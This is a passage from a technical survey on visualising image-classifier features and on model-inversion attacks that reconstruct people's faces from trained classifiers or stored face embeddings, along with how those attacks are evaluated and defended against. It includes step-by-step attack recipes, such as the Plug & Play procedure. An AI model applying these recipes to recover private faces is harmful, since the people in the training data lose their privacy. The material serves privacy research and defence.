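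Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and had to choose the copy that would produce the higher logit for a given class. One group saw MACO images for that class with transparency, another saw them without it, a third saw images from the Fourier method, and a control group saw none. Each person completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes on each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT). The analysis excluded 17 of the 191 participants who had performed significantly below chance.

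Compared with the control group, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.0 with transparency and 2.5 without it. If the control group had been right 60% of the time, odds 2.5 times as high would mean 79%. Compared with the Fourier images, the factors were 1.5 and 1.9. All four differences were statistically significant. The Fourier images did not help significantly compared with no images, and the two MACO groups did not differ significantly.

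ViT was the hardest network to predict. The odds of a correct choice were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 as for ViT, and 1.4 times as high for VGG16. Letting the benefit of the images vary between networks did not improve the statistical model's fit, so the study gives no clear evidence that MACO helps more with deeper networks. The study covered only class logits. Internal units may be harder to predict, because a unit need not correspond to anything with a name.

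The placement of the squares mattered too. In a pilot study with 42 people, one square often covered only background, and the control group chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing any visualisations. Fel and colleagues then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

MACO has since been used outside visualisation, to help test attribution methods. Some of these tests score a method by deleting pixels and replacing them with neutral content. *Back to the Baseline* (2024) showed that the choice of neutral content can change which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues used MACO to search for images that bring a network's last hidden layer close to zero, so that the replacement carries little information for that network but doesn't differ too much from its normal inputs.

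### DeepInversion: statistics stored in the network

The constraints so far come from general knowledge of photographs. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) uses more specific information stored in the network itself. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training by the mean and variance of its activations. The network stores running averages of both for later use. A ResNet-50 holds about 53,000 of these averages.

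Their method, DeepInversion, searches for a batch of images whose internal activations match these records. It minimises

L(x, y) + α₁TV(x) + α₂‖x‖² + α₃R(x),

R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖,

where L is the classification loss for the wanted labels y, μ_l and σ²_l are the means and variances of the channels in layer l for the synthetic batch, and m_l and v_l are the stored ones. If noise drives a fine-edge filter far above its usual average, R rises. The term also constrains later layers, which respond to textures and parts of objects, so it captures much more about an image than its frequency spectrum does.

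Yin and colleagues tested the images by using them to train a new network. The original network, a ResNet-34 with 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, supplied the target outputs. The new network, a ResNet-18, saw no real images during training:

| Images used for training | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.6% |
| With total variation and norm penalties | 30.0% |
| With stored statistics added | 91.4% |
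| With an extra term for variety | 93.3% |

The extra term favours images on which the two networks disagree, so that the search keeps producing examples the new network hasn't yet learned.

DeepInversion also worked on ImageNet. VGG-11 gave the intended label to 80.1% of the images made with a ResNet-50, compared with 6.7% of images made with only the total variation and norm penalties. A new ResNet-50 trained on 140,000 synthetic images reached 73.8% accuracy, while the original had 77.3%.

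The method uses no training images, but these results still depend on information about the training data. Yin and colleagues describe the stored statistics as a history of the data the network was trained on. The statistics are averages over the whole training set, so matching them can give an image the set's typical colours and textures without identifying any one photograph. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs can't use the statistics directly.

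The records also don't separate one class from another, so every synthetic batch must match the same averages, whichever classes it contains. Some of what appears in a picture may therefore come from the dataset as a whole. The images tend to have similar colours and simple backgrounds, such as green for grass and blue for the sea. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because the classifier keeps only the details it needs to tell classes apart, or because every search starts from the same kind of noise.

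Transformers usually lack batch normalisation, so DeepInversion doesn't work on them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring statistics on real reference images. It also matches the full distribution of each channel's activations instead of just the mean and variance. It sorts the activations of the synthetic image and the reference images, then penalises differences between values of equal rank.

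Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in a real image, and 0, 4, 4 and 5 in a synthetic one. The two 4s then have to fall towards 0 and 1. This discourages the repeated eyes or beaks that maximising an activation often produces.

The reference images for a class are random photographs of that class. For an internal unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, and the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to that unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that detects beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on it.

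Görgün and colleagues report clearer images than MACO or DeepInversion on several convolutional networks and on transformers, though all the methods struggled with complex spatial arrangements. Their method takes about 40 seconds to generate an image for a class and two to three minutes for an internal unit, while MACO takes less than 30 seconds. Matching the distributions leaves some noise, so the method adds small total variation and norm penalties to remove it. Because the method imitates reference images, it is poorly suited to finding an unexpected input that the network would score highly.

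### Direct Ascent Synthesis and the cause of the noise

DeepInversion is slow, and Yin and colleagues made it about ten times faster by starting at 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging the image. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* goes further and optimises many resolutions at the same time:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)),

where P_r is a layer of r by r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and each layer is enlarged to full size before the sum. The tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers to make CLIP's representation of the image match that of a caption.

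A simplified version with two layers and no tanh shows the effect. One layer has 224 by 224 pixels and the other 56 by 56, so each coarse pixel covers a block of 16 fine ones. If brightening any pixel in a block raises the score equally, the derivative for the coarse pixel is 16 times that for a fine pixel. One step then changes the block 16 times as much through the coarse layer as through the fine layer, so the total change is 17 times what the fine layer alone would give. For a checkerboard within the block, the 16 derivatives add up to zero, so only the fine layer contributes and broad patterns grow 17 times faster than the checkerboard.

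This is preconditioning again. The finest layer alone could produce any image, so all the noisy images with high scores are still available, but the search tends to reach other images first. The resulting images' power spectrum falls as about 1/f², as in natural scenes, although nothing in the formula requires this.

Besides using several resolutions, the method shifts the image by up to 56 pixels and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The paper reports that neither the resolutions nor these changes are enough alone. In its comparison, ordinary pixel optimisation gave noise, random changes combined with three CLIP models added some structure, and only the complete method gave a coherent picture. One CLIP model is usually enough, so using three matters little.

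Fort and Whitaker conclude that the noise comes from a search that ignores the structure of natural images, and that the network encodes a lot of information about what things look like. The first conclusion is well supported for CLIP, because changing only the search replaced noise with recognisable pictures. The new search can produce a volcano or a city skyline in 100 steps without any adversarial training.

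But the experiment doesn't show that the search is the only cause. CLIP still gives high scores to noise, and the method only makes the noise harder to reach. The method also can't separate patterns left over from the initial weights from faint patterns in the data, because the constraints suppress both. Nearly all the experiments use CLIP, which was trained with captions and may hold more visual detail than a classifier trained on 1,000 labels. Some CLIP models also gave particularly poor images for no obvious reason, and the paper offers no complete theory of why the method works.

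Some of the pictures' quality also comes from the captions. For several images, the search included phrases about lighting and computer graphics to improve the style. It also moved away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise it could raise CLIP's score by writing the requested words into the picture. The resulting image would be readable and would reflect a real property of CLIP, but it would not show the requested object.

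### Transformers and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers now apply these constraints to many kinds of network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* combines Fourier coordinates with random transformations to generate images from three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The images for the class "ladybug" showed red and black spots in all four networks, but the transformer's were more abstract and diffuse. The paper attributes this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image.

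The choice of constraint could be another reason, since Fel and colleagues found that Fourier preconditioning controls high frequencies poorly on transformers. The paper's pseudocode also omits the 1/f scaling. Without it, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, so plain gradient steps would follow the same path as in pixels. If the actual code also omits the scaling, the random transformations probably account for most of the improvement.

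Researchers have also changed the target of the search from single units, which often respond to several unrelated things, to features learned by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a larger learned set. A feature may correspond to one visual idea even when no single unit does, and the same search can maximise it because it is a differentiable function of the image.

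Flovik optimised input images for a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, using total variation, a norm penalty and random transformations as constraints. For a feature linked to golf balls, circular shapes emerged from the noise first, then the dimpled texture.

Zhou and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen features from a convolutional version of DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels. They compared MACO with two methods that use diffusion models as learned priors, and tuned each to reach a similar activation. Four people, who didn't know which method made which images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea. MACO averaged 1.92, the diffusion method that searches over text prompts averaged 1.95, and the one that follows the feature's gradient directly averaged 2.92.

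MACO's images often still had high-frequency artefacts, despite their natural spectrum. Fixing the strength of the fine patterns doesn't determine how they are arranged, so the search can still arrange them in ways not found in photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the opposite risk, because a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

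*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies these features without synthetic images. It shows the patches of real photographs that activate each feature most. Features in early layers often respond to only one or a few patches of an image, so a whole photograph would give little idea of what such a feature detects.

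## Image generators as a constraint on the search

Hand-designed priors describe smoothness, colour and frequency, but they don't include the fact that a face has two eyes above a nose. A generator can supply such knowledge. It is a network G, trained on many images, that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into a realistic image G(z). The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

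maximise f_k(G(z)) over z, with the classifier f and the generator G both fixed.

At each step, the generator produces an image from the current code, the classifier scores the image, and backpropagation computes the derivative of the score with respect to the code. For the FaceScrub network, a generator with a 512-number code reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 512. The generator also restricts the search to images it can produce, whereas Fourier coordinates leave all noisy images reachable and only slow the search towards them.

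### Generators for feature visualisation

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to feature visualisation in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to rebuild photographs from the hidden activations of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The training had three goals: the rebuilt image should match the photograph's pixels, it should produce similar activations, and a second network, the discriminator, should be unable to distinguish it from a real photograph. A generator and discriminator trained against each other form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

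To visualise a unit, Nguyen and colleagues maximised its activation minus a small penalty on the size of the code. They also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs, which greatly improved the images. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from a later, fully connected layer gave coherent objects. The researchers suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so the search has to adjust many areas without any information about the overall layout.

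The same generator, trained on ImageNet, also produced realistic scenes for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 types of place. Its images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, either because these architectures differ more from CaffeNet or because their depth weakens the gradient. A poor image may therefore reflect a mismatch with the generator rather than a poorly trained unit. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

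### Separating realism from the class

Different starting codes often led to nearly the same picture, such as a close-up of a single cardoon plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wanted more varied images. They started from the factorisation

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x),

which gives the same two gradients as Bayes' rule did earlier, one for realism and one for the class. Their update weights the two separately and adds noise:

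x ← x + ε₁∇ₓ log p(x) + ε₂∇ₓ log p(y|x) + random noise with standard deviation ε₃.

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a typical image of any kind, the ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence, and the ε₃ noise term adds variety. Plain gradient ascent has ε₁ = 0, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0.

The balance between ε₁ and ε₂ determines where the search ends. Take the earlier example of two equally common classes of single numbers, centred on +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Without noise and with ε₁ = ε₂, a search for the positive class stops at 1, the most typical value in that class. If ε₁ is a tenth of ε₂, the search stops at about 1.65, which is more extreme than a typical member. If ε₁ is ten times ε₂, it stops at about 0.55, closer to 0, the most common value across both classes. With images, a large ε₁ likewise gave generic pictures instead of members of the class.

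For real images, nobody can write down p(x), but a denoising autoencoder R, a network trained to remove added noise, gives an estimate of the gradient:

∇ₓ log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. For example, if the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best denoiser returns x/(1 + σ²). The formula then gives −x/(1 + σ²), which approaches the exact answer, −x, as σ shrinks.

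This method modelled images poorly and moved slowly from one image to another when applied directly to pixels. It worked much better on the generator's code. The best version replaced the denoiser with the generator and CaffeNet's early layers, which together turned a code into an image and back into a code. It produced varied, often nearly photographic images for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best settings, ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷, are far from those the theory prescribes, so the images aren't true samples from p(x|y).

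The method can also reveal several kinds of input that excite one unit. For an AlexNet unit already known to detect faces, it produced human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. But a generator can still produce fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some images scored highly for the requested caption but were unrecognisable.

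### Reconstructing faces

*The Secret Revealer* used a generator to attack face classifiers. In the first stage, the attacker trains a GAN on public photographs of people who are not in the classifier's training set. An extra loss term encourages different codes to produce different activations in the classifier, so that the classifier can distinguish between the generated faces. In the second stage, the attacker searches for the code that minimises

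−D(G(z)) − 100 log p_k(G(z)),

where D is the discriminator's realism score and p_k is the classifier's probability for person k. The attack runs 1,500 steps from each of five random codes and keeps the result with the highest p_k.

The targets were three networks trained on 64 by 64 pixel photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA dataset. The table shows attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the intended person.

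| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only, searching over pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generator only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generator and classifier | 28% | 44% | 46% |

The attacked networks gave the intended label to all the images from the pixel search, but those images showed nothing recognisable. The generator alone produced realistic faces of the wrong people, and only the combination of the two worked. For face.evoLVe, the intended person was among the separate classifier's top five guesses 76% of the time, up from 1%, which is the improvement of about 75 percentage points mentioned earlier.

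This attack worked much less well when the public photographs differed in style from the private ones. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, using a generator trained on FFHQ, whose photographs show whole heads and backgrounds. Its accuracy was 13.1%. The method from *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which searches for a distribution of codes for each person to get images that are varied as well as accurate, reached 61.6%. Struppek and colleagues' own attack reached 88.5% with the same generator.

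Struppek and colleagues use StyleGAN2, a generator that anyone can download already trained, and reuse it for every target:

1. Draw 2,000 random codes and keep the 200 whose faces already score highest for the chosen person.
2. Improve each code by following the gradient, with random crops of the image at every step.
3. Apply 100 stronger random crops to each finished face, and keep the 50 faces whose average score is highest.

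Struppek and colleagues also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_k. Its derivative with respect to the person's logit is p_k − 1, which shrinks in magnitude from nearly −1 at the start to −0.01 once the probability reaches 99%. The search then stalls while the face still resembles its random starting point. Their loss uses a hyperbolic distance that keeps the gradient large. On a ResNeSt-101, attack accuracy was 94.0% with the full method, 76.0% with cross-entropy instead, 80.5% without the final selection, and 79.4% with a discriminator penalty added. They had left this penalty out because it keeps the faces close to the generator's training photographs, which differ from the classifier's.

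The attack is still a standard test. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) runs it alongside a variant that also adjusts the generator's intermediate features, which allows more flexibility in the images it reconstructs.

### What the generator does to the gradient

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain geometrically why generators help. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the d pixel values, and let J be the generator's Jacobian, a table with d rows and k columns that records how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg. A step of size η therefore changes the code by ηJᵀg, and the image by approximately

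ηJJᵀg.

The columns of J span the tangent space, which contains every direction in which a small change to the code can move the image. Multiplying g by Jᵀ removes any part of it perpendicular to this space.

For an image with three pixels and a code with two numbers, J might have columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). If g = (1, 1, 5), then Jᵀg = (1, 2) and JJᵀg = (1, 4, 0). The largest component of the gradient becomes zero because no change to the code affects the third pixel. The second component becomes four times as large because the second number in the code has a larger effect on the image than the first. JJᵀ is an orthogonal projection only if the columns of J have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In general, it also gives more weight to changes in the image that need only a small change to the code.

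To measure how much of the gradient survives, Peng and colleagues define the alignment score

AS = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖,

where P is the exact orthogonal projection onto the tangent space. A score of 1 means that the gradient lies entirely within the space. Even a random direction scores above 0. It spreads its squared length evenly over all d dimensions, so on average a share k/d falls inside the tangent space, and the score is about √(k/d). For a 512-number code and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, this chance level is 0.058.

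During attacks on standard classifiers, the scores were only slightly above chance. They stayed low even as the classifier's confidence rose, so the search succeeds by using a small part of the gradient.

Peng and colleagues also measured the logit gradients of two standard face classifiers at their training photographs. They estimated the tangent space with the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The decoder's code has 256 numbers for a 64 by 64 pixel image with 12,288 values, which gives a chance level of 0.144. The classifiers scored about 0.15 and 0.18. Even the higher score means that only about 3% of the gradient's squared length lies in the estimated tangent space. The remaining 97% need not all be noise, because the decoder only approximates the data manifold, and any real variation in faces that its 256 directions miss counts as off-manifold.

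They then tested whether better alignment makes a classifier easier to invert. They fine-tuned a face classifier for 100 people with an extra reward for alignment, and attacked versions from different stages of the training:

| Classifier | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
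| Model C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Models A and B recognise faces less accurately than the standard classifier, but the attack is more accurate on them. The rise is only 2.9 percentage points and comes from one attack on each model. Attack accuracy then falls for model C, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model's lower test accuracy. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because alignment and test accuracy changed together. Attack accuracy also rose and then fell for another architecture, IR152.

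Without retraining the classifier, an attacker can improve alignment by averaging the pixel gradient over altered copies of the image before passing the average to the generator. Peng and colleagues used 50 copies, altered either by noise or by random crops, flips and small rotations. For a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, noise raised the attack accuracy of Struppek and colleagues' method from 81.5% to 83.8%, and the transformations raised it to 93.8%. The transformations also raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points on the other five combinations of network and dataset at this resolution.

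The averaging increased alignment, but that may not be the only reason for the gain. Random transformations also remove patterns that fool only one network, which could help because a separate network judges the results. With some weaker attacks on 64-pixel images, averaging made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest that altering copies of an already poor image makes the gradient less informative.

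### Diffusion models

Diffusion models can also serve as the generator. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps Stable Diffusion and the classifier fixed and searches for a text prompt whose generated image strongly activates a chosen unit or class. The images are realistic, but the search can find only images that a prompt can produce, which may be a serious limit for features without a simple description. Prompt search scored barely higher than MACO in the ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected.

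*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks face recognition systems that store an embedding, a list of numbers summarising a face, for each enrolled person. It uses a diffusion model, which generates faces from random noise, to search for a face with nearly the same embedding as the stored one. The person need not be in the recognition network's training data, so a successful attack shows what can be recovered from a stored embedding rather than what the network retains from training.

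The latent code here is the initial noise, which has 196,608 values, as many as the 256 by 256 pixel image, so k equals d and the chance level √(k/d) is 1. If the Jacobian has full rank, the tangent space includes every direction, and projecting onto it removes nothing. The prior must therefore come from keeping the code typical of random noise. If the search moves the code too far from typical noise, the denoising steps amplify the deviation into halos and patchy textures.

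To prevent this, Wang and colleagues start from codes that closely follow a normal distribution and already produce a detectable face. They limit the total change to each code to a Euclidean length of 25 or 35, compared with about 443 for a typical code. They stop optimising once the similarity to the target embedding reaches the highest value found between two real photographs of the same person. Further optimisation barely improves the match on the attacked system and makes other systems less likely to recognise the face.

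### What came from the prior

A realistic picture can contain details that the classifier never learned. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that if a synthesised lawn mower stands on grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs has also learned that lawn mowers are often on grass, and may draw the grass even if it doesn't affect the unit. *Feature Visualization* places learned priors close to dataset examples on its scale of constraints because both give realistic images but risk showing misleading correlations.

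In the face attacks, some of the detail clearly comes from the generator. StyleGAN2 draws whole heads with clothing and a background, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but FaceScrub photographs are closely cropped, so the classifier can't have learned the clothing or background from them. The source of other details is harder to trace. As in the pixel search, a single score leaves all but one direction undetermined, here 511 of the 512 in the code. Many visible features of the face can therefore depend on the starting code and on which features are common in the generator's output.

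When a search over codes fails, it can produce a convincing portrait of the wrong person instead of the obvious noise that a failed search over pixels usually gives. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that all scored close to 1.0 for the same person but lacked that person's characteristic features. The three scores fell almost to zero under random crops, so the attack ends with a selection step that detects unstable scores. This step can't show which details of a face with a stable score came from the classifier.

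One control is to run the generator without the classifier. In *The Secret Revealer*, this gave an attack accuracy of 0%, so the identities in the successful reconstructions must have come from the classifier. When the attacker also had a photograph with the centre of the face hidden, the generator alone had an accuracy of 34%, compared with 78–82% with the classifier. Without such a photograph, the generator alone was right about whether the target wore glasses 78% of the time, and adding the classifier raised this only to 90%, so a reconstruction with the right glasses is weak evidence of a leak. For the diffusion attack, Wang and colleagues compared the reconstructions with random generated faces. On one dataset, with three of the recognition systems as targets, the random faces matched other photographs of the person less than 1% of the time, while the reconstructions matched 75–95% of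 the time.

*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) builds this comparison into a formal definition of privacy, based on how much better an attacker can reconstruct the sensitive data with the model than with only the prior. If the private pictures show faces in front of trees and cars, reconstructing a tree doesn't count as a leak. Like the other comparisons with a baseline, this measures the overall contribution of the classifier or model but doesn't identify its contribution to each detail of a single picture.

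Another control keeps the generator and changes what the classifier has learned. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies of those classes. One network was trained on copies cut into quarters and reassembled in random order, another on copies with their colour channels swapped, and the third on blurred copies. The same generator produced whole, naturally coloured, sharp objects for many of the ordinary classes, and cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred ones for the altered classes. Layout, colour and sharpness therefore depended at least partly on the classifier.

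They also tested whether the generator caused the typical poses in many of the pictures. For five classes whose pictures lacked such a pose, including school buses and tabby cats, they moved the photographs with a standard view into new classes and trained another network. The pictures for the new classes showed the standard view, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows. These results are strong evidence about the properties that the experiments altered, but they don't cover finer details such as the grass under a lawn mower. They also depend on the generator being flexible enough to draw scrambled objects, because one that can draw only well-formed faces would hide a classifier's preference for scrambled ones.

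One can also keep the classifier and change the generator. Struppek and colleagues replaced their photographic generator with one trained on faces from works of art. Attack accuracy fell from 92.7% to 73.1% for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, and from 80.6% to 39.6% for one trained on CelebA. A feature that appears with both generators is less likely to be an artefact of either one, although the two may share biases about faces. Because accuracy depends so much on the generator, a failed attack with one generator is weak evidence that the classifier holds no usable information about a person.

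## How much reconstructed faces reveal

Most of the attack accuracies in the previous section come from a second classifier, the evaluator, which the researchers train on the same private photographs as the attacked network. This method is quick and makes attacks easy to compare, but a classifier can assign high confidence to a picture that looks nothing like the person.

### Scoring a reconstruction

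Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They ran Struppek and colleagues' attack on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub and selected the reconstructions that did not show the intended person. The usual evaluator, an Inception-v3 network, assigned 89.0% of these to that person. As a control, they paired the same number of ordinary photographs of strangers with random FaceScrub identities, and the evaluator matched only 0.9% to those identities. With MaxViT as the evaluator, the figures were 74.0% and 0.2%.

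Suppose 30 out of 100 reconstructions don't show the person. If the evaluator accepts the 70 good ones and 89% of the rest, the measured attack accuracy is 97% when it should be 70%.

Ho and colleagues attribute the errors to adversarial patterns that transfer between networks, especially those trained on the same photographs for the same task. The control shows that the evaluator isn't simply lenient. But unlike photographs of random strangers, the failed reconstructions might still slightly resemble the target in ways that a visual check misses.

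One proposal is to use multimodal language models, which can compare pictures, as judges instead. These models were not trained to tell the same 530 people apart, so they should share fewer patterns with the attacked network. By this standard, the usual evaluator had a high false-positive rate across 27 combinations of attack, network and dataset. A false positive here means a disagreement with the language model, which also makes mistakes.

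Another score uses FaceNet, a face-recognition network that turns each face into an embedding. The score is the distance from the reconstruction's embedding to that of the nearest training photograph of the person, so lower means closer. Since the embedding is meant to ignore pose and lighting, a small distance doesn't show that the attack has copied a photograph. Ranking networks by this distance can also give a different order of privacy from ranking them by attack accuracy. In one comparison described below, attack accuracy was lower for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one (68% against 82%), but the reconstructions from the adversarially trained network were closer to the real faces (0.76 against 0.81).

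Whether people judge a reconstructed face to be recognisable depends on the question they are asked. The workers who judged Fredrikson and colleagues' reconstructions chose among five photographs. A vague face with the right hair and sex may be enough to pick one person out of five, but not one out of 530. Human ratings are also expensive, so papers often show only a few examples. Torp and colleagues chose their examples by the evaluator's confidence, which avoids picking by eye but lets the evaluator's errors affect the selection.

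### Defences and information dependency

Many defences are based on the assumption that a network leaks less if its internal activations depend less on the training photographs. MID penalises an estimate of how much information the activations contain about the photographs. BiDO penalises a related measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private ones, so that fewer weights can store private information.

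Torp and colleagues tested whether such defences really reduce this dependency. HSIC compares a photograph X with the activations Z that it produces:

HSIC(X, Z) = ‖E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ‖²,

where φ and ψ turn the photograph and the activations into long lists of derived features, and E is the average over the training set. The result is zero if no feature in one list is correlated with any feature in the other. They measured HSIC at four depths in the FaceScrub ResNet-152 and attacked each version with Struppek and colleagues' method:

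| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC, from early to late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 71.5, 72.6, 72.8, 62.0 |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| BiDO, retuned | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy by 69 percentage points but left HSIC, a measure of how much the network's activations depend on the photographs, almost unchanged. BiDO, which penalises HSIC directly, slightly raised HSIC. When Torp and colleagues retuned BiDO so that HSIC fell, it protected the network less than before. HSIC fell only at the first three depths and stayed about the same in the activations nearest the output. These results count against HSIC as a measure of what leaks. They don't undermine the idea that leakage requires information,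 because a network that recognises faces must hold some information about them.

In another experiment, the training photographs had shuffled labels, so the network could fit them only by memorising each one. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on test photographs. The attack failed, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.25, compared with 0.77 for the normally trained network. Attack accuracy is meaningless here because each shuffled class contains photographs of many people.

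Torp and colleagues conclude that rote memorisation doesn't cause this kind of leak. However, the experiment doesn't show that a network is private if it memorises its data. Model inversion reconstructs what the photographs in a class have in common, and after shuffling they have almost nothing in common. The weights may still contain enough to recover individual photographs by another method.

A third experiment removed most of the data before training:

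1. Add a layer to the network that multiplies each pixel by its own weight.
2. Train with a penalty that pushes these weights towards zero, and drop the pixels whose weights become negligible.
3. Blank out the dropped positions in every training photograph.
4. Train a new network on what is left.

For the ResNet-152, this deleted 97.8% of the pixels, leaving about 1,100 of 50,176. The new network classified 91.0% of test photographs correctly, and the attack accuracy was 59.2%. An undefended network whose training stopped early, at a similar test accuracy of 91.7%, had an attack accuracy of 63.4%. Deleting nearly all of each picture therefore gave almost no protection beyond what the lower test accuracy would explain.

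The attack can't have recovered the deleted pixels from the weights, because those pixels never influenced the weights. The remaining pixels were evidently enough to identify the person, and the generator, trained on other people's faces, filled in the rest.

This also shows a limitation of some theoretical privacy guarantees, which give a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the training data. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero whatever the true data are. No unbiased estimate of the deleted pixels exists, so the guarantee for them is as strong as possible. But it doesn't apply to an attack that uses a generator, because the generator biases the estimate towards typical faces. Torp and colleagues expect such guarantees to work better against attacks meant to recover exact copies of individual examples.

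### Leakage and adversarial robustness

Torp and colleagues argue that how much a network leaks depends on the features it uses. If it relies on visible features, such as the shape of the nose, the search can reconstruct them. But a network can also recognise the same people from non-robust features, which are patterns that mean nothing to a human viewer. If they are right, networks that leak less should also be easier to fool with small changes to the image.

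They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy was zero for almost every network when each pixel could change by the usual limit of 8/255, so they used much smaller limits. At 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level, the undefended ResNet-152 had a robust accuracy of 89.9% on FaceScrub. BiDO had 84.7%, MID 77.0% and TL-DMI 0%, the same order as their attack accuracies.

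To test the relationship more formally, they fitted a regression to 18 networks, with and without these three defences, on two face datasets and two architectures:

log(a / (1 − a)) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂r(0.0025) + β₃r(0.0005) + β₄r(0.00001),

where a is the expected attack accuracy, t is the test accuracy and r(ε) is the robust accuracy when each pixel value may change by up to ε. The pseudo-R², which plays the role of the share of variation explained, was 0.95. The predictions were off by 4.2 percentage points on average, and test accuracy added almost nothing once the regression included robust accuracy.

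A close fit is easier to achieve with five coefficients and only 18 networks, especially as each defence appears several times. The pseudo-R² was 0.84 with a different attack, which also adjusts the generator's intermediate features. A correlation also can't show whether non-robust features cause the protection or merely accompany it.

Torp and colleagues therefore changed the features deliberately, using a method they call anti-adversarial training. For a photograph x of person y, it chooses a different person y′ at random and trains the network to respond to a tiny change δ that points to y′:

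minimise the average of L(f(x, θ), y) + λ · min L(f(x + δ, θ), y′) over θ, where the inner minimum is over all changes δ of at most ε per pixel value.

In the second term, the visible face is misleading because it still shows y, while the correct answer is y′. Adversarial training does the reverse, teaching the network to ignore δ and output y.

Ten ResNet-152s were randomly split between ordinary training (λ = 0) and the new method (λ = 0.04), five to each. Attack accuracy averaged 84% for ordinary training and 6.5% for the new method. The network used in the main comparison kept a test accuracy of 93.9%.

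This is good evidence that adding the second term reduces what the attack recovers, but weaker evidence about why. The term rewards the network for changing its answer after a tiny change to the image, so it may make the network unstable as well as teach it useful but invisible patterns. The main network's robust accuracy was only 11.9% when changes to the image were limited to 0.00001, which is about a four-hundredth of one brightness level and too small for an ordinary image file to store. Such instability could spoil the gradient that the attack follows, in which case visible information about faces might remain in the weights. The experiment also doesn't show that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI work in the same way.

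### Better-tuned attacks and a second evaluator

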